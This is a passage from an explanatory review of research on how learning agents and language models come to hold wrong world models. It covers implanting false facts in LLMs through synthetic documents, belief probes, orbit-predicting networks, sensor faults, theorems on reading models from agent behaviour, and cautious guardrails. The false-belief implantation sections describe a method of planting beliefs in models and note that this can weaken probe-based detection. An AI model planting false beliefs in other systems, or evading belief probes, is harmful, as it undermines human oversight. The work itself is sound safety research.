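Paraphrases of a single description worked about as well as varied documents when the model was asked about the fact directly, but varied documents made it much more likely to apply the fact elsewhere. So when a network repeats a false sentence, that is weak evidence that its wider model has changed.

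In the second group of tests, the researchers challenged the false facts. They told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense. They also asked it to find the errors in a text based on the false fact, and had another model argue against it for four turns. The model kept affirming most of the false facts. In the debate about Kansas, it defended the invented result by citing high turnout in rural counties. Longer reasoning didn't consistently lead the model to reject the false facts either. In tests on Qwen3-32B with up to about 1,200 tokens (word fragments) of reasoning, the model changed its position partway through in at most 10 percent of cases.

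Beliefs in egregiously false facts were more brittle. The network trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticize a text containing it. A network can therefore apply one model in one task and a conflicting model in another, so there may be no single answer to which of the two it holds.

### Why plausible falsehoods held

Training instilled deep belief in plausible falsehoods, but belief in blatant ones stayed fragile. This is the most relevant result for an agent that might adopt a subtly wrong model. Slocum and colleagues measured how probable the original model considered each false answer before training. On most tests, this probability accounted for nearly 60 percent of the variation between facts. A Bayesian learner would show a similar pattern, since it needs less evidence to accept something it already considers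 fairly probable.

A plausible falsehood also conflicts with less of what the network has learned. An inverse cube law of gravity contradicts much of physics and astronomy, since planets would have no stable orbits under it, while a different result in one Kansas vote contradicts very little. If a false belief fits almost everything else a learner has learned, the learner has few ways to discover the error by checking its beliefs against each other.

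False answers typically began to appear after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or roughly one to five million tokens. Additional documents had the most effect for egregious false facts. The change to the network can be very small. Slocum and colleagues trained an add-on to the network's parameters instead of adjusting all of them, and even the smallest kind of add-on was enough if the network trained on the documents ten times.

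Other results are harder to reconcile with an ideal learner. Removing the people and institutions named in the documents, or replacing them with well-known and credible ones, made little difference. In another test, the researchers began every document with a notice that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. The notice weakened belief in the egregious facts but had little or no effect on belief in the more plausible ones, even though the model could easily identify the documents as false when asked.

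A document with such a notice is at least as probable if Kansas rejected the amendment as if Kansas approved it. Each document's likelihood ratio in favour of the false claim that Kansas approved it is therefore at most 1, and 40,000 such documents shouldn't raise the odds of that claim. The network changed its answer anyway, which is strong evidence that a fixed set of documents can overwrite a correct belief in a trained network even when that belief explains the documents at least as well as the false one.

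The researchers designed every document to promote the same falsehood. Ordinary observations that happen to fit two models, such as the watering robot's needle readings, don't favor one of them so consistently. The experiment shows that a network lacks the ideal learner's protection, but not how often ordinary data would have the same effect.

One change to the training did prevent lasting false answers. Slocum and colleagues trained the model on conversations instead of documents, with an instruction saying that the facts were false but telling the model to pretend they were true. When they later removed the instruction, the model no longer gave the false answers. They suggest that the training had changed how the model plays a role but not its ordinary beliefs. This is plausible, but the experiment measured only the model's answers.

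Across several families of models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, belief in the false facts stayed level or rose with model size. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the trend may not continue in stronger ones.

### Whether the network believes what it repeats

A model could give false answers without representing them as true. Slocum and colleagues tested for this with a probe, a simple classifier that takes a network's activations as input, which are the numbers the network computes while processing text. They trained the probe to separate true statements from false ones on unrelated subjects, such as whether an airline is a company. When they applied it to the implanted facts, it tended to classify the false version as true and the original version as false, except for the most egregious facts.

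The probe gave similar results when the researchers put the false fact in a persuasive prompt instead of training the model on it. Yet models prompted this way often abandoned the fact under scrutiny. The probe may therefore detect what the current text presents as true rather than a lasting belief.

A stricter test used a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, implanted with 20 false facts and 20 true ones. The researchers trained probes to find the false facts and tested each probe on a fact it hadn't trained on. The probes detected most of the false facts, but missed all of those about events after the model's training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. In their summary of the work, Slocum and colleagues treat such misses as a sign of genuine belief. Detection is weaker evidence of disbelief, because a probe can detect a false fact for other reasons. For example, the synthetic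 documents used words expressing surprise far more often than ordinary web pages do, and the probes may have picked up traces of this.

Behavioural evidence also suggests that the trained models weren't just pretending. When a false answer would have caused real harm, they gave it much more often than models instructed to pretend, at least for the subtle facts and the events before the cutoff.

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, found that a prompt can have little effect on what a model believes. They define belief as behaving as if a fact were true, and they count an answer only if it uses the fact without naming the prompt as its source. By this measure, the original Qwen3-8B model believed false facts in its prompt only 9 percent of the time on simple questions. When it went along with a false fact, it almost always named the prompt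 as the source.

They also used a Jacobian lens, which translates a network's intermediate activations into words, and counted words such as "false" and "mistaken". These appeared more often when the prompt contained a false fact than when it contained no fact, which suggests that the original model registered the falsehood. This differs from the result of the first probe in Slocum and colleagues' experiments. The models, prompts and measuring tools all differed, so it is unclear which difference explains the different results, and neither tool alone is enough to determine what a network believes.

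*What happens when you train models on false facts* reports that training a network on false facts makes it harder to separate true statements from false ones with a linear probe. If this holds generally, training on one falsehood could weaken the internal signal researchers would use to find others.

### Evidence that arrives during a conversation

A network's answers can also change while its parameters stay fixed, because it responds to everything in the current conversation. Slocum and colleagues gave a model trained on a false fact a simulated web search that returned a detailed, accurate account contradicting that fact. The model then gave the false answer much less often. But for most kinds of fact, a search result supporting the falsehood swayed the original model about as strongly as an accurate one swayed the trained model.

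The effect of the evidence depended on how the model received it. The same account had the least effect in the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation) and the most when the model found it on a web page while working as an agent. Accounts from users had an intermediate effect, which was larger when the user sounded more authoritative. All of these worked better than telling the model to examine its beliefs or pointing out contradictions.

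The original model switched from a right answer to a wrong one, but this test measured only answers. Some of the change may be reasonable, since a search result is evidence and a model's memory can be out of date. The change also disappears when the evidence is no longer in the conversation, unlike a belief trained into the parameters. Such an error could last longer in an agent that saves its conclusions and rereads them later.

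### Accurate orbits and a wrong law of gravity

Some networks never learn the right model. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a 109-million-parameter network on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions of orbits in new systems explained more than 99.99 percent of the variation in the planets' positions.

Vafa and colleagues then tested whether the network had learned the mechanism behind the orbits. Under Newton's law, the force between a planet and its sun is proportional to *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are their masses and *r* is the distance between them. The researchers used an inductive bias probe, their method of training a network a little further on a new task and examining how it generalizes. A network that already tracked positions, velocities and masses should need only a few examples to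 learn a quantity that depends on them in a simple way.

Researchers gave the network 1 percent of the true forces on the planets of our solar system, and it predicted the rest poorly. In a larger test with 10,000 simulated systems, they used a program that searches for a formula to fit the network's predictions. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of systems, and none was close to Newton's. In one, the force depended on the cosine of the cosine of a mass and not on distance. The same procedure recovered Newton's law from a comparison model that received the true positions, velocities and masses.

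A light planet follows practically the same orbit whatever its mass, so the orbits alone can't reveal its mass or the force on it. This could make it unfair to test the network on forces, but Vafa and colleagues' design reduces the problem. In the test on our solar system, they rescaled the forces for each planet so that its mass no longer mattered. In the larger test, they included two observations with known forces from every test system, which give information about the masses. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with more similar masses, and it did no better.

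The network may not have needed the force to make its predictions. Predicting a planet's next position on an ellipse doesn't require knowing why the planet follows that path, just as predicting where the needle will point doesn't require knowing how much water is in the tank.

Networks trained on the board game Othello showed more clearly which information a predictor may keep. After further training to reconstruct the board from a list of moves, the networks often got the board wrong but still got the set of legal next moves right. They seemed to group boards that allow the same next moves. This grouping is coarser than the epsilon-transducer's, which merges two histories only if they match in every possible future. Two Othello boards can allow the same moves now but different ones two turns later.

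The networks in these experiments never had a correct model, so the experiments don't show that observations can replace a correct model with a wrong one. The inductive bias probe measures how a network behaves when it adapts to new tasks, which doesn't establish what the network represents internally.

### Kepler's model or Newton's

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) found one likely reason Vafa and colleagues' orbit network failed. The network divides each coordinate into 7,000 bins and represents each bin by its own list of numbers. The lists start out random, so those of neighbouring bins are no more alike than those of distant ones, and the network has to learn which bins are close together. Even after training on 20 billion tokens, the best linear readout of the lists explained only 86 percent of the variation in the true coordinates. In this readout, a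 circular orbit became four blurry clouds. Such a poor map would make distances hard to calculate, although Liu and colleagues note that the network could store a better one in a nonlinear form.

They measured how this map develops in smaller networks trained on waves. If *D* is the amount of training data and *V* is the number of bins, the unexplained share of the variation was approximately

0.52 × *V*¹·³³ / *D*¹·¹⁵

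With ten times as many bins, a network would need about 14 times as much data to learn an equally good map. Adding data helped less when there was already a lot, so reducing the number of bins was more effective.

Another solution is to give the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers. Small errors then build up as it predicts one position after another, which may be why Vafa and colleagues found that bins worked better. Liu and colleagues added noise to the past positions during training, so that the network learned to handle slightly wrong inputs. With this change, ordinary numbers gave better predictions than bins at every amount of data they tried.

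A third change, to how many past positions the network could use, determined which mechanism it learned. When it could use a long record, it fitted an ellipse to the positions and continued the curve, as the astronomer Johannes Kepler did. When it could use only the most recent positions, it developed internal representations of the force, as in Newton's theory. Newton's law can predict the next position from only the last two if the time between them is short.

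How much history the designers let the network use therefore determined which of two models of the same orbits it learned. Both can predict the path of an undisturbed planet, but their predictions would differ if a rocket burn changed that path. A model that fitted one ellipse to the whole record would mix positions from before and after the burn, while one that calculated the force from the last two positions could predict the new path once it had two positions from after the burn.

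A short history suits orbits because the recent positions contain all the information needed, but a network that could use only the last two cards would never learn the order of a shuffled deck. Liu and colleagues' work supports the view that a suitable preference can lead a network to the right mechanism, but the designer has to know which preference suits the problem. Like the original orbit study, it compares what different networks learn and doesn't follow one network as it changes models.

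### A learned simulator with faulty sensors

An agent's model can also stay the same while bad sensor readings corrupt its beliefs about the current state. Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues studied this in *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition*, using DreamerV3, an agent that learns a simulator of its environment and uses it to train its policy. At each step, the simulator predicts the hidden state from the history, then revises that prediction using the latest sensor readings. The Kullback-Leibler divergence between the revised prediction and the original measures how surprising the readings are.

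Zollicoffer and colleagues tested trained agents in simulated driving and robot navigation while adding faults such as glare, blocked views and delayed images. The agents received no warning, and at least one sensor always kept working. Noise typically made agents perform worse, and stronger noise raised the simulator's surprise. The researchers therefore had the agent look for the set of sensors that gave the least surprising readings and ignore the rest. They also trained it with randomly missing sensors so that it could manage without some of them. This agent generally kept more of its performance than agents without the selection method. A version for agents with only one sensor rejects badly corrupted readings and relies on the agent's own predictions instead.

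These faults change the simulator's estimate of the current state, which the policy uses to choose every action, so they affect more than outward behaviour. They don't replace a right model with a wrong one, because the simulator's parameters stay fixed during the tests.

The method works only if the simulator's predictions are good enough to show which sensor is faulty. Suppose the watering robot has the water model and a working camera inside its tank. After the pump blocks, the needle still returns to 10 each evening, as the robot expects, but the camera shows only nine litres. A rule that keeps the sensors with the least surprising readings would keep the needle and switch off the camera, the only sensor that could correct the robot's model.

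## What lets an agent find or survive its error

An agent with a seriously wrong model of its environment should eventually fail at some goal. This suggests that an agent that succeeds at enough different goals can't be far wrong. Several recent theorems make this argument precise.

### Reading a model from an agent's choices

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) considers an agent that observes the whole state of its environment. The environment has a finite number of states, the agent can get from any state to any other, and the transition probabilities never change. A goal is a list of things to achieve in order, or a choice between several such lists, and its depth is the length of the longest list. On every goal up to depth *n*, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ is its failure rate.

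A tester can then infer the transition probabilities from the agent's choices between two incompatible goals. Suppose the watering robot has a glass tank, so it can see the water, and each refill command delivers a litre 70 percent of the time. The tester offers it two buttons. Green wins if at most *k* of the next 20 refill commands deliver water, and red wins if more than *k* do. If the robot knows how reliable its pump is, it presses red for every *k* up to 13, because the chance of 14 or more deliveries is 61 percent. It presses green from 14 onwards, because the chance of at most 14 deliveries is 58 percent. The tester can infer the 70 percent delivery rate from the switch at 14 out of 20.

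An imperfect robot has to switch at nearly the same place. When *k* is 14, the wrong button wins 71 percent as often as the right one. A robot with a δ of 0.1 must do at least 90 percent as well as possible, so it can't press the wrong button. A robot with a δ of 0.3 only has to do 70 percent as well as possible, so it could press the wrong button, and the tester's estimate might rise to 75 percent.

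In general, if *P* is a true transition probability and *P̂* is the tester's estimate, Richens and colleagues prove that

|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)))

With *P* = 0.5, *n* = 201 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.053. A depth of 201 allows 100 attempts at the transition, and the share of heads in 100 fair coin flips has a standard deviation of 0.05, so most of the bound is ordinary sampling error.

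The bound is less useful for rare events. If the pump breaks down on one day in 365, the same depth and failure rate allow an error of 0.0055, which is twice the true rate. The robot could do well enough on all these goals while treating a breakdown as impossible, or as three times as likely as it is. Short-sighted agents don't need a model at all. Richens and colleagues construct an agent that is optimal for every goal about the next state, whatever the value of a given transition probability, so that probability can't be inferred from the agent's choices.

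They also tested agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about these agents. The method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√*n* as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

### Random policies and hidden states

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random. The failure rate must then be below one half, because an agent that chooses between the two buttons by coin toss wins at least half as often as the best agent. For 100 attempts with *P* = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the bound on the error rises from 0.053 to about 0.079.

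Simpler goals are also enough. Suppose a pump fails on 20 percent of commands. A robot that knows this would rather bet on seven deliveries in a row than on a single command failing, but would rather bet on that failure than on eight deliveries in a row. If the robot is optimal, these two choices alone show that the failure rate is between 18.8 and 20.3 percent.

Cifuentes shows that the theorem still holds when the agent can't see the state, even if every state produces the same observation. The agent's choices then reveal the transition probabilities between hidden states. This seems to contradict the float example, in which models A, B and C fit the same observations.

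This is because the goals refer to the true states. A tester who can see the right end could ask the agent to bet on how many of 100 floats from the left end will reach the right end. An agent with model A would expect about 10, while an agent with model C would expect none and lose its bets if model A is true. A near-optimal agent must therefore have the right number, but the theorem doesn't explain how the agent could have learned it. The agent would need a lucky prior or help from someone who can see the right end. Cifuentes notes that if the goals refer only to observations, an optimal agent doesn't need to know the underlying world.

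In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) asks what a good agent must be able to predict about its observations. The agent bets on whether a particular result will follow a given sequence of actions, and it only has to do well on average. If the result has a 75 percent chance of occurring, betting against it wins only a third as often as betting on it. An agent that falls 2 percent short of the best possible performance on such bets can therefore choose the wrong side at most 3 percent of the time.

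A single bet shows only which outcome the agent treats as more likely, so a 60 percent chance and a 90 percent chance lead to the same choice. To estimate the probability, the tester also offers lotteries with known odds and notes where the agent switches from the bet to the lottery. With *K* evenly spaced lotteries and an average shortfall of *d*, the mean squared error is at most 2*d* + 1/(4*K*²). For ten lotteries and an agent that performs at 99 percent of the optimum, the bound is 0.0225, which is loose because it allows a typical error of 15 percentage points. Agents with models A, B and C would all pass these tests equally well.

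### What a record of success leaves out

According to these theorems, an agent that is badly wrong about an action must do badly at some goal. This helps only if someone sets that goal before the error does damage. The watering robot has a single goal and meets it every day while the pump works, whichever model it has. The guarantee also applies only to the policy the tester examined. An agent that keeps learning, like the networks that Slocum and colleagues trained on false documents, could pass every test and then change its model.

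Agents may be unable to meet this standard. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove that any suboptimal agent that doesn't choose at random, and whose choices depend only on the current state and the goal, will exceed every fixed failure rate below 1 once the goals are deep enough. Small shortfalls multiply, so an agent that does 99 percent as well as possible at one step does only 0.7 percent as well as possible at a goal that repeats the step 500 times.

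Lu and colleagues therefore test one transition at a time, using goals whose best chance of success depends only on that transition. In one experiment with goals of depth 100, their bound on the error was 0.67 percentage points, compared with 5.31 for the earlier theorem. But the tester needs the true transition probability, or a good estimate of it, to decide whether the agent passes, so the procedure can find an agent's error only where someone can measure that probability independently.

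Without such a check, an observer can draw the wrong conclusion from an agent's behaviour. Lu and colleagues show how to take an agent that does badly on a set of goals and construct a false model of the environment in which the same behaviour would be nearly optimal. An observer who assumed the agent was competent might infer that false model.

In another experiment with this method, an agent planned with an incomplete model of a maze with 625 positions, and it was competent in some parts of the maze but badly wrong in others. When a key and a door were placed at transitions that had passed the test, the agent consistently found good routes. When a pen and paper were placed at transitions that had failed the test, it behaved erratically and often got stuck in loops.

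### Experiments that separate the models

An agent can look for its own errors by choosing actions for what they will reveal. The usual measure is expected information gain, which is how much an action's result is expected to reduce the agent's uncertainty about its models.

| Action | Uncertainty about the result | Expected information about the models |
|---|---|---|
| Refill the tank and see whether the needle trembles | 0.71 bits | 0.0007 bits |
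| Scoop out a litre and see whether the needle drops | 0.47 bits | 0.47 bits |

Scooping out a litre settles the question, while watching the needle tremble gives about 700 times less information. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) compares two kinds of agent, both defined by the computer scientist Laurent Orseau, that seek knowledge instead of reward. An entropy-seeking agent prefers results that it can't predict, so noise distracts it. Given the figures in the table, it would rather watch the needle than scoop. An information-seeking agent maximizes its expected information gain, so it would scoop.

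Both kinds of information-seeking agent eventually behave optimally, by their own measure, in every deterministic computable environment. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* points out that they can focus solely on exploration because they don't have to weigh it against reward. But because a pure information-seeker ignores reward, it would do practical tasks such as gardening poorly, and it would pull a lever that might destroy all future reward if the result was informative enough.

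A fixed schedule of tests is often more practical. Suppose the designer makes the robot lift the lid every seven days. If the pump is blocked, at most seven litres can drain before the robot looks, so at least three remain. A self-confirming belief can't prevent the test, because the schedule doesn't depend on what the robot believes.

The designer still has to know which test matters. Trying small variations on the usual actions may not reveal an error, since the error can be 1/σ² times larger on actions that vary more widely. No test can distinguish observationally equivalent models.

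### Sensors that reveal enough

An experiment helps only if the agent's sensors register the result. *When Is Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning Not Scary?* (Liu, Chung and colleagues, 2022) examines how much the observations must reveal for an agent to learn to act well from a reasonable amount of data. In the paper's worst case, which resembles a combination lock, one wrong action spoils the attempt, but the agent finds out only at the end. With ten possible actions at each of six steps, it may have to try about a million combinations.

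A "weakly revealing" POMDP rules out such cases. In such a POMDP, any two mixtures of hidden states with no state in common must produce different distributions of observations. The number α, a lower limit on the smallest singular value of the table that gives the probability of each observation in each state, measures how clearly the observations separate the mixtures. If a camera correctly distinguishes a full tank from an empty one 60 percent of the time, the smallest singular value is 0.2. It falls to 0.02 at 51 percent and zero at 50 percent.

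The condition can refer to the next *m* observations instead of just one. The data an agent needs then grows polynomially in 1/α and the number of states, but exponentially in *m*. A robot with only the needle never meets the condition, but one that can open the lid does.

Liu and colleagues' algorithm keeps every model that makes the data nearly as probable as the best-fitting model does. From this set it picks the model that predicts the most reward, carries out the best policy for that model, and updates the set with the results. If the prediction was too high, the results will show it. An agent that learns this way can't keep avoiding an action because it wrongly believes the action is harmful, but it must be able to start afresh after each attempt. It would pull a possibly ruinous lever at once. The algorithm also takes an impractical amount of computation, since finding the best policy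 in a POMDP is very hard even when the right model is known.

Revealing observations guarantee that an agent can act well, but not that it learns the right mechanism. In the float example, sensing either immediately or after one float distinguishes any two non-overlapping mixtures of the three positions, yet models A, B and C all still fit the data. Liu and colleagues can still guarantee a good policy because they assume that rewards depend only on observations, which rules out goals such as avoiding an unseen cliff.

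### Acting on the most cautious theory

If an agent can't find out which of its models is right, it can still choose actions that are acceptable under all of them. Bengio and colleagues propose a guardrail that works this way. It ranks the models by posterior probability, then keeps each model that has at least a share *c* of the combined probability of itself and all the models above it. It refuses a proposed action if the probability of harm under any of the models it kept is above a set limit.

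If *c* is below 5 percent of the true theory's prior, the true theory is guaranteed at least a 95 percent chance of staying in the set, however long the system runs. If it does stay, the guardrail never underestimates the true probability of harm.

The watering robot gave the counter model a prior of 0.9, so *c* has to be below 0.045. After the 91 trembling readings that reversed the odds, the counter model still has a posterior of 9.6 percent and stays in the set. Suppose harm means a morning when the plants get no water, the limit is 5 percent, and the pump breaks down about once a year. A full tank covers the first ten mornings. Under the counter model, the chance of a dry tank passes 5 percent about four weeks after the robot last looked inside. The guardrail therefore makes the robot open the lid every four weeks, even though the robot now believes the water model. If the set also includes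 a version of the counter model in which the pump breaks down weekly, the robot has to look every ten days.

Bengio and colleagues also apply this to the theory that predicts recorded harm instead of actual harm. As *c* gets smaller, the probability approaches 1 that both theories stay in the set until the recorder first fails. If the true theory counts tampering with the recorder as harm, the system can refuse even the first attempt.

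The guardrail's drawback is inaction. If the tank's lid is welded shut, the robot can't look inside, so after four weeks the guardrail would bar it from relying on the tank any longer. That wouldn't save the plants, which also die if the robot stops.

Bengio and colleagues measured this tradeoff in a game with ten actions, whose average rewards depended on a hidden list of ten yes-or-no values. A reward above a certain level caused an explosion that ended the game. With a small *c*, the guardrail blocked almost every action, and the agent rarely exploded but earned little. With *c* close to 1, it blocked few actions and the agent often exploded. At intermediate values of *c*, it performed about as well as a simpler guardrail that averages the predicted harm over all the theories.

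Larger classes of theories make the problem worse. A simplicity prior gives a true theory that is 30 bits long a probability of about one in a billion, so the 95 percent guarantee requires a *c* below about one in 21 billion. A *c* that small lets in so many theories that at least one is likely to predict disaster from almost any action. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that simple theories may keep predicting harm from harmless actions however much data the agent gets. They suggest that a mentor could demonstrate safe actions, but leave the problem open.

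### Hypotheses that leave details open

The guardrail's guarantee requires the true theory to be among the candidates. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced infra-Bayesianism in 2020 as a theory of learning for agents that can't meet this requirement. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues built a small working version in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026).

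An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can be a set of probability distributions, with no probabilities assigned to its members. For example, a hypothesis could specify that commands move the needle but leave open how often it trembles. This would cover the vibrating pipe even if the designer had never thought of a pipe. The agent judges each policy by its expected reward under the distribution in the set least favourable to it, and chooses the policy for which this reward is highest.

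Bayes' rule discards the possibilities that an observation rules out. If each distribution in such a set is updated this way, the one that was worst beforehand may not be the worst afterwards, so a worst-case agent could abandon a good plan halfway through. The infra-Bayesian rule keeps the agent's later choices consistent with its original plan by adding to each distribution's score the reward that distribution predicted for the discarded possibilities. If every hypothesis contains only one distribution, the rule reduces to Bayes' rule.

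Aryal and colleagues tested agents with two options. One gave a reward of 1 unit 70 percent of the time, and the other gave the same reward 30 percent of the time. In "risky" worlds, the first option also had a small chance of losing 1,000 units. The Bayesian agents started with a probability that the world was risky, while the infra-Bayesian agent prepared for both possibilities. Regret is the expected reward an agent loses compared with the best policy for the actual world.

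| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

Caution prevented most of the catastrophes that a bad prior caused, but it led to much more regret in safe worlds. In those worlds, each choice of the worse option adds 0.4 to regret on average, so the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret of 39.6 corresponds to 99 such choices. The Bayesian agent with the right prior made one. All the agents had both kinds of world among their candidates, so the experiment shows that caution helps against a bad prior but doesn't test whether it helps when the right model is missing.

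In another test, the agent knew only that one option would pay between 30 and 70 percent of the time and the other between 40 and 80 percent, and that these chances could change at every step. It always chose the second option, which guaranteed at least a 40 percent chance of paying. It would have kept doing so even if the first option had paid more often for a long time, because an opponent could have been setting a trap.

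Worst-case agents can learn in more favourable settings. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) replaces the single distribution behind each option with a set of distributions and proves limits on an agent's regret. In one special case, total regret after *N* steps grows roughly in proportion to √*N*, so the average regret per step shrinks toward zero. The paper leaves open when such an agent can run efficiently and how to extend the method to environments whose states change.

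Preparing for the worst can also lead to the wrong action, as it did for the agent that learned from the factory log. But when no observation can separate the models, it at least makes the decision independent of the agent's prior. In the float example with the cliff, a worst-case agent stays put however unlikely it thinks model A is. If model C is true, the agent will keep refusing to float forever and miss a gain of 1 each time.
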